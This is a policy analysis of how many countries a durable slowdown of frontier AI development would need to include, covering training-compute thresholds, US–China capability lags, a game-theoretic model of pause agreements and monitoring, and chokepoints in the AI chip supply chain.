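# How Many Jurisdictions a Durable Slowdown of Frontier AI Would Need to Include

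## What a slowdown must cover to keep development from moving abroad

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A slowdown is any deliberate restriction that delays more capable models, from a limit on the size of new models to a full halt. Governments can enforce a slowdown only where their power reaches, and AI companies work in more than one country. If the United States alone limited what its companies may build, companies elsewhere could carry on, and one of them might eventually build what American law forbids. That would be a leak, which means that restricted development continues or catches up somewhere the restriction does not reach. A holdout is a state that stays outside the slowdown. The minimum membership of a slowdown is the smallest group of states whose restrictions keep everyone else below the restricted level for a stated time.

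Published views differ widely on who must take part in a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a plan that starts with Anthropic, the American company that he runs and that develops the Claude models. The plan then extends to companies across the democracies, and later to coordination with authoritarian governments. Companies could continue training models but would take enough time to make each one safe. Amodei argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. By contrast, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to halt progress toward AI much smarter than people, potentially for decades, and concluded that the halt must cover all countries.

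These positions conflict less than they seem to. A country with a lead can slow down without other countries' agreement until the lead runs out, but a halt meant to last for decades would outlast any lead. The number of states needed therefore depends on what the slowdown restricts (training runs, chips, research or all three), at what level, and for how long.

### How developers make a frontier model

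A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output, such as a question into an answer. Developers choose a design, gather enormous amounts of text and other data, and have computers gradually adjust the parameters until the model predicts the data well. Further training teaches it to write code, solve scientific problems or hold a useful conversation. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name the technical ingredients as data, algorithms (the model's design and training methods) and computing power, and add the skilled people who combine them.

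Compute, short for computing power, is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. A training-compute cap is a legal limit on that total. The largest runs need AI chips, which are specialised processors that perform many operations at once. These chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022.

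States can count and withhold chips more easily than any other ingredient of AI development. Sastry and colleagues give several reasons. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it occupies thousands of chips in one place and draws a great deal of power. A chip is a physical object, so a seller can refuse a buyer. Its speed is known, so officials can measure and check how much computing someone has. A handful of firms also control key steps of production. Data, methods and finished models are harder to control because copying them takes nothing away from their owner, and a copy crosses a border in seconds.

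A large data centre is hard to hide, even inside a mountain with its own diesel generators. Powering 200,000 chips that way would require about 20 tank trucks of fuel every day, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for a halt.

The case for watching chips has weakened somewhat since Sastry and colleagues made it. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain to better algorithms and considers compute an essential input but a looser gauge of progress than outsiders assume. Chips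 are still the easiest thing to count, but their number is now a weaker guide to what their owner can build.

### Developers, suppliers and hosts

A state can matter to a slowdown in three roles. Developer states, today chiefly the United States and China, are home to the companies that train frontier models.

Supplier states are home to firms whose products are essential for making advanced AI chips. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from the research institute Epoch AI. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes, and on fast memory from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

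Host states have large numbers of AI chips on their territory, whoever owns them. A host can matter even if it has no frontier developer, because a developer shut out of one country could try to rent or buy compute in another. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so a developer might seek some of the rest. The United States fills all three roles. It has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, compared with about 10% for China, according to the customs-based estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

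Which role matters most depends on the restriction. The few governments that supervise the suppliers could enforce a ban on making new AI chips, but the ban would leave every installed chip running. A training-compute cap must also include the host states, because someone has to check what the installed chips are doing. Restrictions on research would have to cover the most countries, because researchers can move abroad far more easily than a chip factory can. The book's website puts the number of people able to improve frontier algorithms in the hundreds or low thousands, while noting that the world has tens of millions of software engineers.

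A slowdown could also limit something other than FLOP. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, partly because loss does not reflect the later training that teaches a model to code or solve problems.

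Each way of measuring a slowdown has a drawback that affects membership. Under a FLOP cap, better methods let all developers, including those in member countries, build stronger models without breaking the rule. A limit on loss or capability avoids this problem, but a foreign government cannot measure either from satellite images. It needs the developer's cooperation or an inspector with access to the model, so verifying such a limit depends more on the host state's consent than counting chips does.

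### When a holdout starts to matter

A holdout state matters once it can get enough compute to develop AI beyond the restricted level with the methods available at the time. That compute can include chips on its own soil, chips it rents abroad and chips it smuggles in, so a state that owns no chips may still matter.

The condition about methods matters just as much. xAI, an American developer, trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some observers suspect xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its competitors had. A holdout with plenty of chips but dated methods could fall short in the same way, and one with excellent methods could get by with far fewer chips.

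How many chips is "enough"? Grok 4 offers a useful yardstick. Epoch AI puts its training at about 5×10^26 FLOP, about the largest run reported in 2025, and a reference run of that size turns a cap into a number of chips:

- An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second.
- Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, each does about 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second.
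- A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so one chip contributes about 3.46×10^21 FLOP.
- Dividing 5×10^26 by 3.46×10^21 gives about 145,000 H100-equivalents.

The assumptions are ordinary. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains nearly the same calculation for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, in which 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation for three months give about 3×10^26 FLOP.

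Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Anthropic and Amazon use at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion. The reference run would use a fifth of that site for a hundred days, or all of it for three weeks.

The largest runs have since grown. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about twice as many as the reference run. The table applies the same arithmetic to runs of other sizes, using New Carlisle's cost of about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings.

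| Training run (FLOP) | What that size corresponds to | H100-equivalents for 100 days | Cost of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 290 | $14 million |
| 10^25 | Threshold Anthropic favours for regulating large developers' models | 2,900 | $140 million |
| 10^26 | Upper bound for most Claude models of 2026 | 29,000 | $1.4 billion |
| 5×10^26 | Grok 4, the reference run | 145,000 | $7 billion |
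| 10^27 | GPT-6 Astra, roughly | 290,000 | $14 billion |

A lower cap therefore needs more members. Few states could assemble 145,000 H100-equivalents, but almost any state, and many companies, could buy 290. Breaking a cap of 10^24 FLOP would not by itself put a holdout at the frontier, since today's leading models took far more compute to train. Scher and colleagues set their cap low because nobody knows what size of run becomes dangerous, and because a run of any given size yields a better model each year. A small holdout would at first reduce the safety margin that the low cap provides.

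Anthropic's disclosure has already prompted a dispute over how much margin is left. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls it really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be dangerous. In a reply on the same page, Vladimir Nesov points out that McCandlish spoke of most Claude models, not all. Nesov, an outside observer, guesses that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took about 3×10^26 FLOP, and that a developer using newer methods could match it with 10^26. Even on this more reassuring estimate, matching Fable 5.0 would take about 29,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of the reference run.

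The 145,000 figure is uncertain. It could be too high, because most H100 estimates assume 16-bit arithmetic. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, so a developer who trained in 8-bit arithmetic could manage with about half the chips. The figure could also be too low, because the reference run counts only the final training run. Companies also use a great deal of compute on experiments to find out which training recipe works, and a holdout that could not copy a recipe would have to run such experiments too.

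A developer with fewer chips can also compensate by training for longer. About 20,000 H100-equivalents could complete the reference run in two years. Companies avoid runs that long because better chips and methods would make the model outdated before it was finished, although runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training. A slowdown reduces the need to hurry, because a holdout can train slowly without the leaders moving further ahead if they have stopped. A restriction meant to last five years therefore has to account for smaller stocks of chips than one meant to last six months.

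### Joining by signature and falling within reach

A slowdown can cover a state that never agreed to it. The United States already limits which AI chips companies may sell to China, and it and several allies control exports of the machines used to make chips. A state with no chip industry of its own depends on sellers who must obey such laws. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, also held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and the American government can give them orders about their data centres abroad as well as at home.

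Restricting a country through foreign export law is weaker than having it sign the agreement. A signatory can pass its own laws, admit inspectors and restrict research, which a foreign export office can't do for it. Export law also doesn't cover chips that a state already owns, and it gives the state a reason to build its own supply. After Huawei was cut off from TSMC, it developed a separate manufacturing chain for its Ascend chips, which made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

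The chips a holdout already owns would also go out of date more slowly in a slowdown. Epoch AI finds that a leading chip design drops out of frontier training about four years after its release, because newer designs do more work per dollar and per watt. In a slowdown, old chips would only have to train models to the level at which everyone else had stopped.

These factors change how many jurisdictions a slowdown must include. Suppose a state has no chip factories, and its one large data centre belongs to an American company. The slowdown covers that state even if it hasn't signed an agreement, as long as the company obeys American law and nobody else sells the state chips. But if the state buys 145,000 H100-equivalents of its own before the restrictions begin, the slowdown needs its consent.

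## How long one country, or two, could hold the rest back

A slowdown that leaves some developers out lasts only until one of them reaches the level at which the leader stopped. The time a developer needs to do this is its catch-up time. If a slowdown has to last longer than the nearest holdout's catch-up time, its members must either bring that holdout in or find a way to hold it back.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They add that it is unclear how far today's frontier is from superintelligence, so a developer that catches up would not necessarily have built anything catastrophic.

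Both estimates rely on one source, the country charts in *AI Trends*, a page kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The charts track the score of each country's best model over time, so they show the follower's lag, which is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current score.

A lag differs from the time a follower would need to catch up after the leader stopped, because it is measured while both sides are working at full speed and the follower can learn from the leader's latest work. Lags also change quickly. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) put the American lead over China at less than three months, down from more than a year.

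### How far China trails

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single scale, offers a longer record. American developers have made every model at the top of the index since 2023, and the best Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or a little over one point a month.

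Scores from 2026 fit that average. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored 153.2 in Epoch AI's August table, almost the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out six months earlier. The measurement is imprecise, however, because Epoch AI's margin of error for Qwen3.7-Max runs from 151 to 160 points, and the frontier takes about eight months to rise nine points.

Two government bodies have tested Chinese models and disagree somewhat about how far behind they are. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be roughly eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The model did worse in the agency's private tests than DeepSeek's technical report suggested. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same model and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and put them four to seven months behind,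 NDTV reports, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that it tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a text ranking by Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed estimate of six to nine. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, went further and titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

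Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, was less impressed. He thought the model did better on benchmarks than it would in practice, and noted that its preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Such judgments also depend on when they are made, because the gap between Chinese and American models is narrowest just after a big Chinese release and widens again with the next American one.

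The estimate can also shift by months depending on how it is calculated. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and eight points. The frontier usually takes about seven months to advance eight points.

Most of these estimates put China four to eight months behind, so six months is a reasonable figure. If China could catch up in that time or less, an American halt would gain much less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

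### The nearest developers outside both countries

If China stopped too, the next developer in line would probably be Mistral AI in France. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, names France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as the notable model makers after the two leaders. Epoch AI's list of scored models includes models from the Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, and from Britain's Stability AI. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Mistral Medium 3.5* adds LG AI Research and Naver in South Korea and Sarvam in India, but acknowledges that Sarvam's models are not state of the art.

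These developers' lag in 2026 has to be worked out from the scores. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scores 135 in Epoch AI's August table. American models first passed that score in September 2024, so Mistral was only about eight months behind when it released the model, close to China's average lag.

Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* reports that the model ranked 25th of 115 at its release and now ranks 157th of 248, and that the best score has since climbed to 173. If Mistral had made no progress after May 2025, it would now be a little over two years behind. Its newer models have not brought it near the front. Vals AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* lists a model from April 2026 in the bottom third on 16 benchmarks.

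Scher and colleagues' estimate of a "couple of years" therefore looks plausible, but it is near the top of the range. Mistral's true lag is probably shorter than two years once its newer models are counted. The other developers seem to be further behind. The Emirates' Falcon-180B, released in September 2023, scored below OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was already 18 months old.

Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American parent company, Alphabet. An earlier Epoch AI table lists Google DeepMind's models under both countries, though the accompanying text counts every frontier model as American. The August 2026 table lists the company under the United States alone. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* divides each multinational model's training compute equally among its countries. Even then, the United States and China account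 for nearly all of the estimated total.

An American halt would cover Google DeepMind without Britain's agreement, because the American government can give orders to Alphabet, which controls the London laboratory and supplies its computers. If Google DeepMind counted as a British developer, Britain would be months behind the frontier rather than years, and a halt by the United States and China would seem to leave out a developer about as close to the frontier as China's best. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, scores about six points below the leading model in the August table, or roughly five months of progress. An American halt would not stop the London staff from joining another employer, and Britain would become a holdout in its own right if they did so and that employer could get enough chips.

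### Why catching up can take longer than the lag

A follower makes progress in two ways. It does its own research, and it picks up what the leader has already worked out. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds a model of a slowdown on this distinction. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, describes the follower's speed with this equation:

dB/dt = a · e^(γt) · φ(B)/φ(0) + δ · (F − B)

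F is the leader's capability and B is the follower's. A capability of 0 means AI that automates the engineering work of machine learning, and 1 means AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

The first term is the follower's own research. It starts at speed a and grows at rate γ as the follower gets more compute. It also grows with φ, which reflects how much AI models help with the research. The second term is diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader. Each month the follower closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap. If the follower gets ahead, this term drops to zero.

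Because of diffusion, a leader that stops can stay ahead for longer than its original lead. While the gap is wide, the follower has a lot to copy and advances quickly. As the gap closes, less is left to copy, and the follower has to make the remaining progress mostly through its own research.

A simplified version, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, makes the effect easy to calculate. If G is the gap when the leader stops, then:

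- The follower starts at speed a + δG, so at that speed it would close the gap in G / (a + δG) months. This is the original lead.
- Its speed falls as the gap narrows, so the actual catch-up time is ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG / a compares diffusion with own research at the start.

Suppose the gap is 100 units. Each month, the follower gains 3.4 units from its own research and closes 13.2% of the remaining gap through diffusion. At first it gains 16.6 units a month, which would close the gap in six months if it continued. It covers the first 50 units in a little under four months. By then the monthly gain from diffusion has halved, and the other 50 units take about eight more months. Closing the whole gap takes 12 months, twice the original lead.

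The follower in Gan's main example also starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, but its own research speeds up over time. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start and closes 10.6% of the gap each month.

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took both it and the lag from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals. Nobody has measured the diffusion share directly, and Gan calculated the share that would make the two figures consistent. The result depends heavily on the lag. In the simplified version, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94% if the follower is four months behind and 58% if it is eight months behind.

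Twelve months may be too long for China. In the main example, the follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support. But China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, according to Epoch AI's customs-based count.

Gan also calculates catch-up times for followers that are still six months behind but have more compute. In the model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a follower with about 7% of the leader's compute needs 9.1 months to catch up, and one with about 18% needs 7.6. China's share of a seventh falls between these, which implies roughly eight months. This estimate is rough because companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and because Chinese researchers may get more or less out of each chip than Americans do.

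Even with no diffusion, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up on the leader's last six months of work in 4.4 months, because it would have more compute than the leader had at the time. China is not close to matching the leader's compute, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

The United States could lengthen its lead by guarding its methods more closely or by restricting China's chips. In Gan's model, halving the diffusion of methods to the follower adds about three months to its catch-up time, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds a month and a half. Neither measure would make a one-country halt last for years.

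A leader could also slow down without stopping. As long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, the follower never overtakes it. In the main example, the leader needs to devote only about 0.86% of its compute to making models more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. The gap shrinks almost to nothing, though, so the leader stays ahead with no time to respond if the follower speeds up. If the leader devotes only 0.5% of its compute to capabilities and a quarter to safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

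### What a second country adds

Gan's estimates of risk suggest that a second country's participation matters most after the first year. They start from the assumption, also taken from the AI Futures Project, that one country developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If two countries race, the chance is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, the chance drops to 29%. If both countries pause for those 12 months, it drops to 27%.

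The leader cannot pause alone for longer than 12 months without being overtaken. Two countries can pause together for longer, and a 24-month pause by both lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7%.

These figures assume that the first country to reach the top of the scale ends the danger everywhere, perhaps by stopping the other's project. If the follower continues its project anyway, the chance of catastrophe after the same 24-month pause is 79%. In that case, the benefit of a joint pause depends much more on how safely the follower behaves after the pause ends.

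A badly timed slowdown in one country could increase the risk of catastrophe. Gan tests a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. The rule takes effect late, when models are most capable, and gives the follower time to build equally dangerous models with less safety research. If the follower keeps racing, the chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%.

### Why a two-country pause weakens over time

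Suppose both countries have agreed to stop, and the follower then restarts in secret. The leader must find out and restart its own work before the follower overtakes it. Its time to do so depends on the follower's catch-up time on the day the cheating begins.

A secret project that starts later needs less time to reach the leader's frozen level, even if everyone has kept the agreement until then. The gap in capability stays the same, but companies keep installing chips, so the project starts with more compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months.

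The table shows how this affects a planned 36-month pause. The third column gives the monitoring needed to deter cheating, measured as the average number of times a month inspectors would discover a secret project if one existed.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Discoveries per month needed | Will both countries pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
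| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

Gan gives each outcome a value to work out how likely detection must be to deter cheating. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and cheating without being caught in time 3.2. A country that is caught in time returns to the race. Cheating is therefore no longer better than restraint once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, because a 68% chance of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1.0 average out at about 2.5.

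Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At the cost Gan assumes, that pays for at most 0.056 discoveries a month. At that rate, inspectors need 6.89 months to have a 32% chance of finding a secret project. After month 18.9, the follower can catch up in less time than that, so the agreement costs each side more than it is worth.

Deterrence here is weak. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. A government that wanted better odds against cheating would have to pay for more monitoring, so the agreement would stop being worthwhile sooner.

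Two changes would make it last longer:

- Both countries could commit to the same safety research and let the other side verify it. Gan estimates that this would make cooperation safer and so more valuable, which keeps the agreement worthwhile until month 25.5.
- Cheaper monitoring would help more. At half the cost, the agreement holds until month 31.8. By then so little of the 36-month pause remains that a secret project could not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

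Other changes shorten the time for which the agreement is worthwhile. If the leader needs two months to restart after discovering a secret project, the agreement is worthwhile only until month 10.9. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never sign. They also never sign if the follower has as much compute as the leader, unless monitoring becomes cheaper. With China's present share of compute, the agreement would end between month 2.5 and month 8.

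None of these dates is a forecast. Gan calls the inputs illustrative and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. In the example, each government values control over the future four times as much as survival without it.

Another debatable assumption in the model is that being overtaken is a decisive loss. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the follower passes the leader's frozen level, but the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. The assumption that cheating benefits the follower therefore holds only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example as a military advantage.

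The direction of change carries over to real agreements. A joint pause becomes harder to protect as compute accumulates, even if neither side has cheated. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the United States and China, includes a five-year pause. On Gan's inputs, monitoring would probably have to become much cheaper during a pause that long.

### The third state

Gan's model has only two players, so it cannot be used to estimate how many other states a pause needs. A third state that never signed would have no reason to hide its work, and better monitoring between the United States and China would not stop it. Before it caught up, the two would have to persuade it to join, cut off its supply of chips, or resume their own development.

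If France would take about two years to catch up, the American-Chinese agreement in Gan's main example would fail before then, at month 18.9, because of distrust between its members. If monitoring cost half as much, distrust would not end the agreement until month 31.8, so France would catch up first. A one-year pause might therefore need only the United States and China, while a three-year pause would also need to include France, and probably South Korea, the Emirates and Britain.

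Two years is a weak estimate of how long France would take to catch up, because it is based only on how far behind France is. Mistral might need longer, because it would have to close the last part of the gap largely through its own research. It might need less time if investors and researchers moved to France as the only place where frontier work was still legal, or if Mistral could start from a Chinese open-weight model.

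More compute would also speed it up, as it does for the follower in Gan's model. In that model, catch-up time falls during a pause only because compute keeps growing. If the supply of new chips stopped, a secret project begun in the third year would have no more compute than one begun in the first. A third state would have only the chips it already owned or could get from others.

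## Which countries could cut off the supply of AI chips

Only a few countries can carry out the hardest steps in making AI chips. They could refuse to supply a country that stays out of the slowdown, which would limit the training runs that country could attempt. They could also stop making advanced AI chips for anyone, which would end the growth in compute that makes a long pause harder to maintain.

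### From a design to a finished chip

American companies design most advanced AI chips. Nvidia sells the most, and AMD, Google and Amazon also design their own.

Chip factories use light to print designs onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes machines that can print with it in volume. ASML gets the mirrors from Zeiss in Germany, the only supplier, and makes the light source at a subsidiary in San Diego. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can print fairly fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra pass adds cost and defects. ASML also leads the market for the best DUV machines, though Nikon in Japan sells them too.

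Other machines coat, etch, grind and inspect the wafers. Their main makers include Tokyo Electron and DISCO in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. Japanese firms also produce most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the printed pattern.

Fabrication and final assembly happen mostly in Taiwan. TSMC supplies two of the three scarce inputs that Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks for the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon: wafers from its advanced 3- to 5-nanometre processes, and CoWoS packaging, which joins the processor and its memory on a single base. Samsung and Intel also own EUV machines and could do some of this work, but they could not soon replace TSMC. Bloomberg Economics, in a report carried by Insurance Journal (2026), estimates that a US-China war over Taiwan would cost the world economy about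 $10.6 trillion in its first year. The loss of Taiwan's processors is a large part of the damage it describes.

The remaining scarce input is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked so that they can feed data to the processor quickly. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), SK Hynix took 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. Samsung may have overtaken SK Hynix in the third quarter. The investment bank Bernstein used South Korean export statistics to estimate HBM sales of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, as reported by 권 (2026) in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Both companies are South Korean, so their ranking doesn't affect which states a slowdown would need to include.

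| Step | Main firms | States that would all have to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Best DUV machines | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan |
| Fabrication at 3–5 nanometres | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

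The table leaves out China's own firms, which can do most of these steps at a lower standard or in smaller amounts.

### Why one refusal can be enough

A chip has to go through every production step, so a holdout that loses access to any one of them cannot get a finished chip. But a holdout turned away by one supplier can go to another that performs the same step, so cutting off a step requires every state with a capable supplier to refuse.

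Let M be the set of states that refuse to supply the holdout, and let Sᵢ be the set of states whose firms can carry out step i. The holdout is cut off if M contains every state in Sᵢ for at least one step i. The smallest group that can cut it off is therefore the smallest Sᵢ.

The Netherlands could cut off the supply of new EUV machines by itself. Germany could also block production by withholding Zeiss's mirrors, and the United States by withholding the light source. Refusing to sell new machines keeps China, which has never received an EUV machine from ASML, from making the densest chips. But it does not affect machines already in use, so it would not slow TSMC or stop countries such as France or the United Arab Emirates from buying finished chips.

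If a holdout buys its chips, other countries have to cut it off later in the supply chain. The American government can forbid Nvidia and the other American designers to sell to it. The holdout could then pay for its own design and ask TSMC to fabricate it, so Taiwan would have to refuse as well. South Korea would too, because Samsung could also fabricate the chips.

The United States can sometimes restrict chip supply without the consent of the other governments in the supply chain. Under the foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that TSMC is exposed to American restrictions because it relies on equipment from the United States and its allies. The United States has restricted TSMC's sales of advanced chips to China since 2022.

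More than one country supplies high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If South Korea refused to supply a holdout, the holdout would lose access to more than four-fifths of the world's HBM, but Micron, a US company, could still sell to it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will use 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 to make chips worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Micron has 18% of HBM revenue. If its share of output is the same, it could supply enough for about eight million H100-equivalents a year at that ratio. The reference run takes 145,000, so a holdout would need less than 2% of Micron's annual HBM output. Cutting off the supply would therefore require both South Korea and the United States to refuse.

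Closing two steps gives some protection against a supplier that changes its mind. Suppose each government has an 80% chance of keeping to its refusal for as long as the slowdown lasts. The EUV step needs only one government, so it has an 80% chance of staying closed. The memory step needs two, so its chance is 64%. A holdout that needs both can get past them only if both fail, which has a probability of 0.20 × 0.36, or about 7%. That figure is too low because real governments' decisions are linked. A quarrel with Washington, or a change of policy there, could open both steps at once.

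*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) estimates what would happen if the American chip industry stopped all sales to China while other suppliers kept selling. American firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. South Korean firms would gain $21 billion, firms in the European Union $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion and Japanese firms $12 billion, while Chinese firms would gain only $9 billion. About four-fifths of the lost sales would therefore go to firms in places whose governments could have stopped sales too. The study, published by the think tank ITIF, assumes that the United States does not use the foreign direct product rule to block sales by foreign firms. It also covers every kind of semiconductor, and most kinds have more alternative suppliers than AI chips do.

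If the United States, Taiwan and South Korea refused to sell AI chips to France, France could ask the Chinese company Huawei. Cutting off other countries therefore requires China's participation once China has chips to spare.

### How far China is from a supply chain of its own

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its newest, the Ascend 950, performs about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Within the margin of error, the share is at most 6%.

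Much of that output depends on foreign parts, and memory is the tightest constraint. The table breaks down the 2026 estimate by memory source. The last column counts each Ascend 950 as half an H100 and assigns the rest of the total to the older 910C.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from China's CXMT | 380,000 |
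| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

If foreign memory had run out before 2026, Huawei could have made only about 120,000 H100-equivalents with HBM, slightly too few for the reference run. It would still have had the 950PR, but Huawei designed that chip for the stage at which a trained model processes a prompt. The chip's slower memory would probably make it a poor choice for training.

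CXMT is China's largest memory maker. Its share of the overall market for DRAM, the type of memory used to make HBM, rose from 4% to 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. The share slipped to 9% in the third quarter, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Counterpoint's figures. Counterpoint expects further pressure as CXMT's competitors ship more expensive HBM.

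Epoch AI's forecast depends on CXMT increasing the capacity it devotes to HBM from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that, with only Chinese HBM, Huawei could then make about one million H100-equivalents a year, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

That percentage is relevant to whether Huawei will catch up with Nvidia. Other analysts, including McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, agree with Epoch AI that it cannot. But in a slowdown, a holdout would only have to reach a fixed amount of computing power. If the members had stopped at the reference run, a holdout would need a cluster of 145,000 H100-equivalents, however many chips Nvidia made. One million H100-equivalents a year would be enough for nearly seven such clusters.

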